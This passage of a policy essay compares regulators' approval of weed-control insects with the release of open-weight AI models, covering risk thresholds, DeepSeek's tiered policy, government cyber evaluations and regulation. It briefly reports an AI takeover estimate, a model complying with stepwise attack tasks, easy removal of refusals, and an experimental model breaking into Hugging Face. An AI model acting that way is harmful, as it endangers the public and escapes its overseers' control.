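A threshold also helps testers decide how many insects to test. Withers and colleagues studied a weevil that might attack a native New Zealand shrub. They calculated that if only 2 percent of the weevil's larvae could develop on the shrub, testers would need about 300 replicates for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, roughly ten times what New Zealand testers normally use. But if attacks happen only when relative survival is above 0.34, and 80 percent of larvae survive on the weed, testers mainly need to detect a survival rate of about 27 percent. At that rate, the chance that ten larvae all die is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4 percent. Estimating the score accurately takes more insects.

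The evidence behind the threshold is fairly thin. By 2010, New Zealand had released 49 weed agents, but Paynter and colleagues could use only 23. Some of the others hadn't developed on any non-target plant in the country, and for the rest, nobody had surveyed the plants they might attack. Regulators had approved all 23, so the data probably include few of the riskiest insects. Paynter and colleagues also tested the threshold on the same cases they had used to find it.

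According to Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts*, a later, separate study by researchers in North America supported the approach, but also showed that common screening methods can't eliminate the risk without excluding some agents that would be safe in the field.

The score also depends on which test supplies the egg counts. The original choice tests of the broom seed beetle would have given tagasaste a score of zero. The Portuguese gorse pod moths strongly preferred gorse to a trefoil when they had both, but in no-choice tests the number of eggs they laid on the two plants did not differ significantly. The no-choice result better predicted what the moths did in the field.

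A similar score for AI could multiply a model's tendency to do something dangerous by its ability to do it. This would make more sense for unintended harm than for deliberate misuse, since most users don't change a model's default behavior. For deliberate misuse, the score would be seriously misleading, because a model that refused every request would score zero even if users could easily remove the refusals.

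### Harmful agents released and safe agents refused

A regulator can release an agent that turns out to be harmful, or refuse one that would have been safe. A stricter threshold for release keeps out more harmful agents but also more safe ones.

A simple calculation shows how a regulator could set the balance. Let p be the probability that an agent is harmful, H the damage it would do in that case, and B the benefit it would bring if it were safe. On average, releasing it is better than refusing it when (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which means:

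p < B / (B + H)

If controlling the weed is worth $20 million and a harmful agent would do $180 million of damage, the regulator can accept up to a 10 percent chance that the agent is harmful. A regulator who considers only the risks effectively values the benefit at zero. That lowers the limit to zero, so no agent with any chance of causing harm can pass.

Landcare Research praises New Zealand's system because it weighs benefits as well as risks, and quotes Paynter's view that assessments should also count the damage a weed will do if nobody acts. That damage grows with delay. South Africa took about seven years to clear the silverleaf nightshade beetles for release, and a weed that spreads by 10 percent a year would almost double its area in that time (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95).

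The formula leaves out a good reason for caution, which is that a regulator can reverse a refusal but usually not a release. This matters less when the weed itself is doing permanent damage, for instance by crowding out a rare native plant. Regulators may also find it easier to defend a refusal, because people will blame the weed for the damage that follows. Biologists have found that approval is becoming harder to get in several countries, and that some agents with a good record in the field would fail under today's rules.

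### The case for publishing weights

AI developers can make the same two errors. If they publish a dangerous model, other people may use it to cause harm, and if they withhold a safe one, the public loses whatever good it would have done.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several practical advantages of open-weight models. People can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require. The institute's Model Transparency team does some work of this kind.

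DeepSeek similarly argues in its policy that open weights speed up academic research and innovation and let outsiders check how a model behaves. It also says they let defenders build protective tools on their own machines, so society depends less on any single provider. ChinaTechNews notes that foreign companies can keep sensitive data on their own systems by running DeepSeek's models themselves.

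Open weights also make it harder for a few companies to control access to AI, although users may come to rely on a few developers of open models instead. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the Chinese government has given these models substantial support, which is not guaranteed to continue. It is also unclear whether the developers can build a lasting business on them.

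### Greenblatt's argument for accepting a large cost

The trade-off is hardest for models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that publishing such models would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average. He thinks it would probably still do more good than harm.

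Greenblatt's estimate compares a world with these open models to one where only well-guarded closed models have the capability. Most of the deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so his total of about 100,000 implies an increase of about 0.3 points or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the everyday benefits of open weights are worth that much.

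He accepts the harm because he expects a greater danger later. He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30 percent, and the expected deaths from this and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity. Open weights could reduce that danger by helping safety researchers outside the big companies, who can retrain the models and study their internal workings. They could also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help prevent a small group from using it to seize power.

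With about 8 billion people alive, 20 percent is 1.6 billion deaths. Open release would make up for one year's 100,000 deaths if it lowered that toll by only one part in 16,000. This explains how Greenblatt can accept so many deaths, but it also makes his conclusion fragile. He acknowledges that open weights may help outsiders build more capable AI, which he considers probably harmful. If that raised the toll by one part in 16,000, open release would cause twice as many deaths. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the argument depends on a judgement about whether open weights help safety research more than dangerous research.

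A commenter on Greenblatt's essay doubted that publishing the largest models helps safety research much, because researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and worked mostly with far smaller models. The commenter argued that developers could publish small models, which take longer to become dangerous, and keep the largest ones closed without losing much of the research benefit. Greenblatt answered that researchers do use some fairly large models and will use larger ones as their tools improve, though he agreed that the benefit is very uncertain. Another commenter warned that publishing a model near the frontier would help states such as North Korea, which probably couldn't build one from scratch but might be able to retrain it.

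The point about small models seems the stronger objection because it suggests society could get most of the benefit at much less risk. Greenblatt himself says open weights would be substantially less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

He also doesn't campaign for open release at this level, which he calls "a large tax in blood". He expects it to become harmful once models can speed up AI research considerably, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. In the meantime, he wants developers to remove dangerous virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third. He thinks stricter checks on people who order synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at this stage.

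### Marginal risk and the gap between open and closed models

Developers often ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools and models. OpenAI made this comparison before releasing gpt-oss, as did Thinking Machines Lab before releasing Inkling. Few developers try to estimate the total number of deaths a model might cause.

How much a new open model adds depends on which existing models it is compared with. It may be no more capable than the best closed models, whose providers can still block misuse, but much more capable than other open models.

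AISI has measured the gap between these two baselines in cyberattack skills. Through most of 2025, leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 6 to 10 months earlier. By mid-2026, the gap had shrunk to between 4 and 7 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, including finding software flaws and breaking codes. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated networks. In one, a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

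AISI is less confident in the network results because it has fewer of them. It also didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the results apply only to cyber skills. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and it was too early to know how soon open models would match them.

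AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards.

A developer could also use the gap to argue that its release makes little difference. Suppose an open model with a certain skill would lead to 100 attacks a year, but a competitor will publish a similar model in six months anyway. Publishing now adds about 50 attacks in total, rather than 100 every year. The calculation is correct if the competitor does publish. But if each developer publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation is self-fulfilling, and no single developer's marginal risk reflects the harm they cause together.

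Test scores can also hide marginal risk, because a model no more skilled than an older one may be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, based on advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### DeepSeek's three levels

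DeepSeek built its policy of December 2026 around comparisons of this kind. It published a 12-page summary on December 3 but had removed the file from its website by the next day, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), though others had saved copies.

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest available open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through online services. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so a model that is unremarkable overall can reach the top level in one area. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) sets out the conditions.

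| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a safety margin |

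A red line is a level of danger that a release must not reach. DeepSeek bases its red lines on a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five red lines across the four areas, defined by where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable those misusers to do. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release.

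DeepSeek also records each possible harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. The cumulative contribution is presumably what the release adds to the total effect of a series of releases, which a comparison with the latest model would miss. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

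The skill needed to reach each level rises as other developers release better models, and AISI's results show how quickly this could happen. In February 2026, an open model as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 would have been L3, because it would have matched the best closed models. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed much better. GLM-5.2, which was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, would therefore have been L2 in June. Once its weights were public, a slightly weaker model would have been L1. DeepSeek had no such levels at the time, but under its current rules, nearly the same skill would have gone from the strictest level to the most lenient in about five months.

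### How small steps add up

A rule based only on marginal risk can therefore allow a large increase in danger, one small step at a time. Suppose the strongest open model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, and a regulator allows each new release to score up to 3 points more than the best model already available. Each release then becomes the reference for the next.

| Release | Score | Increase over the reference model | Increase since the start | Decision with a fixed limit of 60 |
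|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 | Allowed |
| 6 | 58 | 3 | 18 | Allowed |
| 7 | 61 | 3 | 21 | Refused |
| 10 | 70 | 3 | 30 | Refused |

Every release passes the marginal test, but the tenth scores 30 points above the starting model. The regulator would have refused a single release that went from 40 to 70. The steps needn't come from the same company, so ten developers could each take one and truthfully report that it added very little. If the test can't detect a 3-point difference, they could all report that they had added nothing.

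A fixed limit prevents this because it doesn't change when someone publishes a better model. In the example, the seventh release fails no matter how small its own increase is. Recording the cumulative increase also helps, because the regulator can then see the total of 21 points at the seventh release as well as the latest 3, but it can't stop a release unless someone has set a maximum total.

The biologists' score doesn't have this problem because Paynter and colleagues always divide by the insect's performance on the target weed, which doesn't change as regulators approve more insects. If regulators instead allowed each new insect to do slightly more damage than the last one approved, they could eventually release insects they would once have rejected immediately.

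### Why a fixed limit is hard to set

Paynter and colleagues could look for their threshold in field surveys because New Zealand had already released the insects, and most of the damage was slight. AI developers have few recorded cases that connect a test score to harm. They also can't wait for more cases, since the harms they most want to prevent include pandemics.

Developers may set a limit and still be unable to tell whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of causing mass casualties. A company can add safeguards to a closed model in case it has crossed the limit. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether that much doubt is enough reason to withhold it.

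Where to set the limit also depends on conditions outside the model. If suppliers of synthetic DNA checked their customers more carefully, the same biological knowledge would be less dangerous. Better software tools could make the same weights more dangerous by letting people do more with them. A fixed limit of 60 on one test could therefore become too strict or too lenient, even if the model's score doesn't change.

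ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek handles these difficulties with expert judgement rather than fixed numbers. The company promises to publish the reasons for each release, but not its full analysis of how far its most capable models are from the red lines. Judgement lets DeepSeek adapt to changing conditions, but makes it hard for outsiders to notice if the limit gradually moves. Greenblatt would accept a company weakening its limits if it made a clear public case that admitted the disadvantages, though he doesn't expect companies to make one.

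DeepSeek's red lines also don't bind other developers. If another company published a model that crossed one of them, DeepSeek's next model could be almost as dangerous and still count as L1. DeepSeek says it won't release any model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable, but at L1 it doesn't require the red-line analysis that would be most likely to reveal that danger.

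## Who approves a release, and whose territory it reaches

DeepSeek sets its own limits, and a committee inside the company applies them. In most countries that release insects to control weeds, a government agency, not the biologists, decides whether an insect may leave quarantine. But the insect may then spread to countries where that agency has no authority.

### One application through the US system

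Suppose a university researcher has found a leaf beetle that might control an invasive weed. APHIS issues permits for such organisms under the Plant Protection Act of 2000. The researcher needs one permit just to bring the beetle into a quarantine laboratory.

Before testing starts, the researcher can send the list of test plants to the Technical Advisory Group (TAG). Its members come from agencies such as the Forest Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Environmental Protection Agency, and Canada and Mexico also take part. A member who knows of a rare relative of the weed can ask for it to be included. Adding a plant at this stage delays the work much less than discovering after years of tests that it was missing.

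When the tests are finished, the researcher submits a petition for release, which describes the weed and the damage it does, the beetle's biology and test results, and the plans for release and monitoring. TAG's members comment on the petition, and the group recommends for or against release. Its advice doesn't bind APHIS, and a favourable recommendation only starts the next stage.

APHIS then has two reviews to complete. Under the Endangered Species Act, it must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about any protected species the beetle might affect, including animals that feed or nest in the weed. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, it usually prepares an environmental assessment and invites public comment. If it finds no significant impact, it can issue the release permit. Otherwise it has to write a much longer environmental impact statement. (In July 2025 the Department of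 Agriculture replaced APHIS's own procedures for these assessments with a single set for all its agencies, but the 1970 act still applies.)

Getting from first survey to release commonly takes about a decade and can cost more than a million dollars, most of it spent on exploration and testing. Official review alone can take years. Canada released *Hypena opulenta*, a moth that eats invasive swallow-wort vines, in 2013, and the United States approved it in 2017. In 2014 Canada released a psyllid that feeds on Japanese knotweed, and the United States approved that insect in 2020.

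The saltcedar beetles show why officials became careful about endangered species. APHIS had planned to keep the beetles well away from the nesting range of the southwestern willow flycatcher. People moved some to southern Utah anyway, and from there the beetles spread into the bird's habitat. In 2010, after a lawsuit, APHIS stopped allowing people to move the beetles between states, but by then they were spreading on their own.

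### The complaint that approval has become too hard

Hinz and colleagues write that approval is becoming harder to get, especially in the United States, despite rigorous testing. They also object that biological control gets more scrutiny than herbicides and machinery, which also harm native plants, soil and animals. A land manager who wants to spray or plough doesn't have to go through this approval process for each weed.

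Hinz works for CABI, an organisation that develops biocontrol agents, so she has a stake in the answer. Her review documents a fall in attacks on other plants, but this could also be a reason to keep the rules strict, since they may have helped to cause it. The complaint is most convincing where a delay adds no information. If the tests were complete in 2013 and nobody ran new ones before 2017, the extra four years did not make the decision better informed, though the delay was useful if officials spent it checking a protected plant that testers had missed.

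### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's Biological Control Act of 1984 grew out of a dispute over whether Paterson's curse was a weed. Graziers called the plant that because it can poison livestock, but beekeepers valued its nectar, and people in parts of South Australia called it Salvation Jane because it provided fodder in dry years. When CSIRO prepared to release insects against it, beekeepers and graziers who wanted to keep the plant went to court in 1980 and stopped the programme.

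Parliament responded with a law that lets the government hold a public inquiry, declare an organism a target, and approve agents against it. After that, people who lose out can no longer block the programme with a lawsuit. An inquiry found that controlling Paterson's curse would do more good than harm, and releases went ahead.

Australia has seldom needed this procedure since. Ordinary applications go through the Biosecurity Act 2015, which replaced the old quarantine law, and through national environmental law. Officials consider the target weed before the agent, so people can dispute the weed's value before anyone spends years on host-range tests.

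New Zealand regulates releases under the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act of 1996. The applicant, often a regional council acting for several others, submits an application to the Environmental Protection Authority. The authority publishes it, gives the public about 30 working days to comment, and holds a hearing if someone asks to speak. A committee then decides. The process usually takes months, but applicants may have spent years beforehand testing the agent and consulting Māori groups and others.

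Under New Zealand's act, the committee must refuse an organism that is likely to displace native species significantly in their natural habitat or cause certain other serious harms, however useful it would be. If the organism passes these minimum standards, the committee weighs its benefits against its risks and costs. DeepSeek's lowest level lacks this combination of a fixed limit and a comparison.

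### The international standard

The main international rules are in ISPM 3, a standard under the International Plant Protection Convention. The convention's members adopted it in 1995 and revised it in 2005. It sets out what importers, exporters and governments should each do when they move a living control agent. The importer supplies documents on the pest, the agent and possible harm to other species. The government assesses the risk before import or release, makes sure shipments are correctly identified and free of contaminants, and keeps records so that people can trace what was released and where.

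ISPM 3 leaves the decision to release an organism to the importing country. No international body has to approve the release, and a neighbouring country that expects the organism to spread into its territory has no veto. The standard can therefore improve a country's decision without changing whose interests the decision serves.

### In AI, the developer usually decides

Most developers of open-weight models are applicant, tester and regulator at once. DeepSeek has partly separated these roles. According to ChinaTechNews, its policy requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of the teams that release it. Publishing a model's weights is also a separate decision from hosting the model, so approval to host doesn't cover publication. Future model cards, the documents that accompany a release, are supposed to describe the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing.

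An ethics committee must approve the weights of any model at DeepSeek's two higher levels. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts.

China's general rules on science ethics committees, in force since December 2023, also set a minimum of seven members, but they call for some to come from outside the organisation. Outside members matter here because DeepSeek's managers and product staff may gain from a release. TAG's members can be wrong or slow, but they don't work for the applicant. If DeepSeek's committee approves a model against its evaluators' advice, nobody outside the company has a formal right to know.

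A committee like this is still better than an unrecorded decision by one executive. It makes specific people responsible, and DeepSeek requires internal written records for models at the top level. A government or court could later demand those records if it had the power to.

### GLM-5.2: an official assessment after the release

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the federal government, completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8, and published the results on July 17 (CAISI, 2026).

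CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI rated the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which agrees with what Britain's AISI found on short tasks. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known flaw in a web browser's code into a working attack, GLM-5.2 achieved 21 percent of the possible goals, compared with 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

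GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step but contained no malicious wording, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber capabilities or safeguards.

CAISI tested the model after its release. It didn't test a version with the trained refusals removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The equivalent in biological control would be testing a beetle that was already in the field and omitting the no-choice test.

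An assessment at this point can still help companies learn what attackers may now be able to do and help officials learn how quickly open models are improving. But CAISI could only describe GLM-5.2. If it had found something alarming on July 8, people would already have been downloading the weights for three weeks.

### What the law required by late 2026

The European Union had the most demanding rules. Its AI Act exempts some open models from some requirements. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that, to qualify, the developer must use a free and open licence, make no money from the model, and publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

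The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of such models must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure, whether the weights are open or closed. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign it write a safety framework for the company and a report on each model, and submit both to the EU's AI Office. The Commission also expects reports of serious incidents, and asks developers who haven't signed to explain how they will comply instead.

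A developer can publish once it has done its own assessment and met these duties, without waiting for the AI Office to approve the release. The office's powers, which took effect on August 2, 2026, are mostly to intervene. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, wherever they are based. The AI Office can also order a developer to withdraw a model, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Withdrawing an open model would remove only the official download.

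Enforcement of the EU AI Act has only just begun. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

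The EU rules also have a gap that matters for open weights. Someone who modifies a model may take on a developer's duties if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the person most likely to make an open model dangerous would usually fall below the threshold, although other laws might still apply to what they do with it.

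US federal law had no equivalent as of August 2026. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that the US government had no legal tool for controlling model weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was to take effect. By July 2026, people in Washington were discussing a ban on open models from particular countries. MacCarthy argued the same year that the government's AI risk review should also cover open-weight models.

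Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most heavily trained models to publish a report when they deploy one. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The law's main safety duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so these duties may not have applied to the developer of what was probably the strongest open model in the world. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

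China regulates AI services that companies offer to the public, but had no law requiring special approval to publish weights. Scholars have proposed one. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers of basic models would only file information with regulators. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive ones would in principle stay closed. The Ministry of Commerce has also talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models.

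Even without a specific law, Beijing could use legal or other means to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. He concludes from this that officials did not consider GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

| Place | Before a developer publishes weights | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | For systemic-risk models, notify the Commission and reduce the risks | Demand information, evaluate, fine, order withdrawal |
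| US federal government | No approval for open weights | Test the published model |
| California | Publish a report, plus a safety framework if the company is large | Seek fines for breaking these rules |
| China | No special approval for open weights in law | Stop a Chinese company's release, formally or informally |

None of these systems resembles the permit that a weed biologist needs.

### Insects that crossed the border

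Of the 457 weed agents that Hinz and colleagues reviewed, 67 reached other countries by themselves or by accident. Fourteen of these (21 percent) attacked plants other than their targets, compared with 13 percent of all agents. The difference may not mean much, because an insect that spreads widely encounters more plants, and more people might notice the damage.

Eight of the 14 had also attacked other plants in a country that released them deliberately, so a neighbour could in principle have learned of the danger from the record there. For the other six, the releasing country had no record of such attacks, perhaps because the plants at risk did not grow there.

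The cactus moth is the best-known case. South Africa introduced it in the 1930s, after it had succeeded in Australia. In 1957, biologists took moths from South Africa to Nevis, a small Caribbean island where native prickly pears had taken over heavily grazed pasture. The moth thinned the cacti, and Montserrat and Antigua soon introduced it too. Over the next three decades it turned up in Puerto Rico, Hispaniola, Cuba and the Bahamas. People helped it reach some of these places, and it may have reached others on its own.

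A collector found the cactus moth in the Florida Keys in 1989. It may have flown or been blown from Cuba, but it may also have arrived through the plant trade, since inspectors in Miami had repeatedly found its larvae on ornamental cacti from the Dominican Republic during the 1980s. In the Keys it attacked the semaphore cactus, already one of the rarest plants in the country. It then spread up the Atlantic coast to South Carolina and west along the Gulf, and had reached Texas by 2018. Mexico, which borders Texas, has dozens of native prickly pears and grows some of them as crops.

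No US agency had approved the moth for Florida. The people who released it on Nevis had a real cactus problem, and the moth had an excellent record as a control agent. A careful test would have confirmed that it eats prickly pears, which they already knew. They didn't weigh the value of prickly pears a thousand miles away.

### A wasp that arrived during its own tests

An organism can also bypass a regulator without being released abroad. The brown marmorated stink bug, an Asian insect, became a serious pest of American orchards around 2010. US government researchers were already studying *Trissolcus japonicus*, a tiny Asian wasp that kills the bug's eggs by laying its own inside them. They kept the wasp in quarantine while they tested whether it would attack native stink bugs.

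In 2014, before they had finished, researchers found the wasp living wild in Maryland. Genetic tests showed that the wild wasps didn't match the quarantine colonies, so rather than escaping from a laboratory, they had probably come from Asia by accident, perhaps inside stink bug eggs on cargo. Other populations soon appeared on the west coast and in Europe.

The tests had shown that the wasp prefers its target but can also develop in the eggs of some native species, including the spined soldier bug, a predator that eats garden pests. That might have been a reason to refuse a permit. Once the wasp was established, the question was no longer whether to let it in but whether to help it spread, and researchers in several states began breeding and distributing it. Hinz and colleagues list 19 weed agents that also arrived by accident and that people then spread on purpose, three of which attacked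 plants other than their targets.

In 2018, New Zealand, which didn't yet have the stink bug, approved the wasp on condition that nobody release it unless the pest arrived. Its regulators could weigh the evidence before an emergency or an accidental arrival forced the decision.

An AI model has also spread without anyone approving it. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Better security might have prevented this, but a rule on what developers may publish would not have, just as a stricter permit system would not have kept out the wasp. The same applies to any closed model whose weights someone could steal.

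### What one refusal achieves

A country's refusal works only if the organism can't easily arrive from elsewhere. Australia refused the silverleaf nightshade beetle that South Africa had released, and its decision held because an ocean separates the two countries. The United States had less control over the swallow-wort moth, since Canada had released it on the same continent four years earlier. Every country is in the position of a close neighbour when an open-weight model is released, because a government can tell companies not to offer the model but would find it very hard to keep the model's files out of the country.

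The same is true between companies. *Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous, after minimal evaluation. Even careful developers can produce a bad result together. Suppose that several of them have built similar dangerous models, and each has a probability q of wrongly judging its own to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n developers publishes is:

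1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of mistakenly releasing a model that should be withheld, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A single release exposes the public even if the other nine developers correctly refuse. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it would arise even if nobody was reckless or in a hurry.

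This is a good argument for common standards, and especially for letting one developer's refusal count for others. If developers shared their evidence, a company about to release a model would learn that nine competitors had evaluated similar models and held them back. Sharing only the tests would help less, because ten companies could all repeat the same testing flaw, as two laboratories did with the broom seed beetle.

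If ISPM 3 had existed in 1957, officials on Nevis would have had to assess the moth more formally, but they might well have approved it anyway, because Nevis benefited while most of the harm fell elsewhere. A common procedure for AI could fail in the same way if each government counted only the risks to its own people. The procedure would also have to cover harm to other countries, and the countries exposed to that harm would need some say in the decision.

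It would also have to bind major developers outside the United States. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that limits on US companies won't stop malicious people elsewhere from getting capable models once these are freely available. Hall also describes how open access helped defenders when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The company used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

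Stoica's argument is strong for a model no better than what people can already download. It is much weaker for the most capable models, because very few organisations can build them. Any of dozens of governments could have introduced the cactus moth, but a leading developer that keeps its weights closed delays others from downloading that capability. The delay gives defenders the preparation time that AISI describes. This benefit shrinks as competitors catch up, and disappears when one of them releases the weights of a comparable model.

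An agreement is also more feasible for AI models than for insects, because there are few leading developers. Webster argues that Chinese officials, like American ones, have reason to fear cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and might act if the danger became clear. He also suggests that they may be counting on the danger appearing first in the United States, because the leading American models are about six months ahead. Countries that release weed agents after others have tried them use a similar strategy, but they often have years of field records. New Zealand took six years to discover that the gorse pod moth was living on other plants. Six months may be long enough to notice a spectacular failure, but probably not one that develops slowly.

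## Change after release: evolving insects and retrained models

A regulator who approves an insect also approves its descendants, which nobody has tested. An insect that breeds twice a year goes through 20 generations in a decade, in a new climate and among new plants. If its diet can evolve in that time, the results of host-range tests apply only to the insects tested in quarantine. An open-weight model can change much faster, because people retrain it on purpose.

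### Have weed agents evolved new diets?

Biologists long assumed that evolution would make control agents more specialised and therefore safer. Critics challenged this in the 1990s. In *Is host-specificity of weed biological control agents likely to evolve rapidly*, van Klinken and Edwards (2002) reviewed the evidence from more than 350 released species.

They separated two kinds of genetic change. An insect might become able to use a plant it couldn't use before, which would widen its fundamental host range. Or it might get better at using a plant already within that range, for instance because females laid eggs on it more readily. They found no weed agent that had widened its fundamental range, and only one that might have got better at using a plant it could already use.

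Most of the other alleged cases came from loose wording. Weed biologists often wrote "host shift" whenever an agent was found on an unexpected plant. One South African paper reported 20 such shifts without suggesting that any insect had changed genetically, but later writers cited them as examples of rapid evolution.

The one possible case is *Chrysolina quadrigemina*, a beetle released in California in 1946 to control St John's wort. In 1975 someone noticed the beetle on a related garden plant. In a laboratory test, larvae survived better on the garden plant if their parents had been collected from it rather than from the weed. But the test used only 30 larvae. People had also been planting more of the garden species along roadsides, so the beetles may simply have encountered it more often.

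Van Klinken and Edwards also give reasons to expect such changes to be rare. A beetle population that thrives on the weed is under little pressure to do slightly better on a poor alternative, and a population that began with a few imported insects may lack the genetic variation to do so. Adopting an entirely new host plant is harder still, because the insect usually has to change in several ways at once. When an Asian planthopper moved from a wild grass to rice within the last 250,000 years, its larval growth, egg-laying and adult feeding all changed, apparently through separate mutations.

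They identified one dangerous exception, in which a single deterrent chemical is all that keeps an insect off a plant. Any of several mutations might then let the insect ignore the chemical. They knew of no such case among weed agents.

Insects can quickly change how they use plants already within their host range. In one population of an American checkerspot butterfly, the share of females that preferred a newly arrived European weed to their native host rose from under 10 percent to over 50 percent in eight years. Nobody had kept systematic records of which plants were attacked by insects released against weeds, so similar changes could have gone unnoticed. Both reviewers also worked for CSIRO, which develops such insects. If they are right that the fundamental host range rarely changes, that supports thorough no-choice testing, because a test that measures this range properly should stay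 valid for a long time.

### A beetle that moved south

The review covered what insects eat. In 2001, a year before the review appeared, US researchers began open releases of *Diorhabda carinulata*, a leaf beetle from China and Kazakhstan that eats tamarisk (saltcedar). The beetle kept eating tamarisk, but it evolved in a way that changed where it could live.

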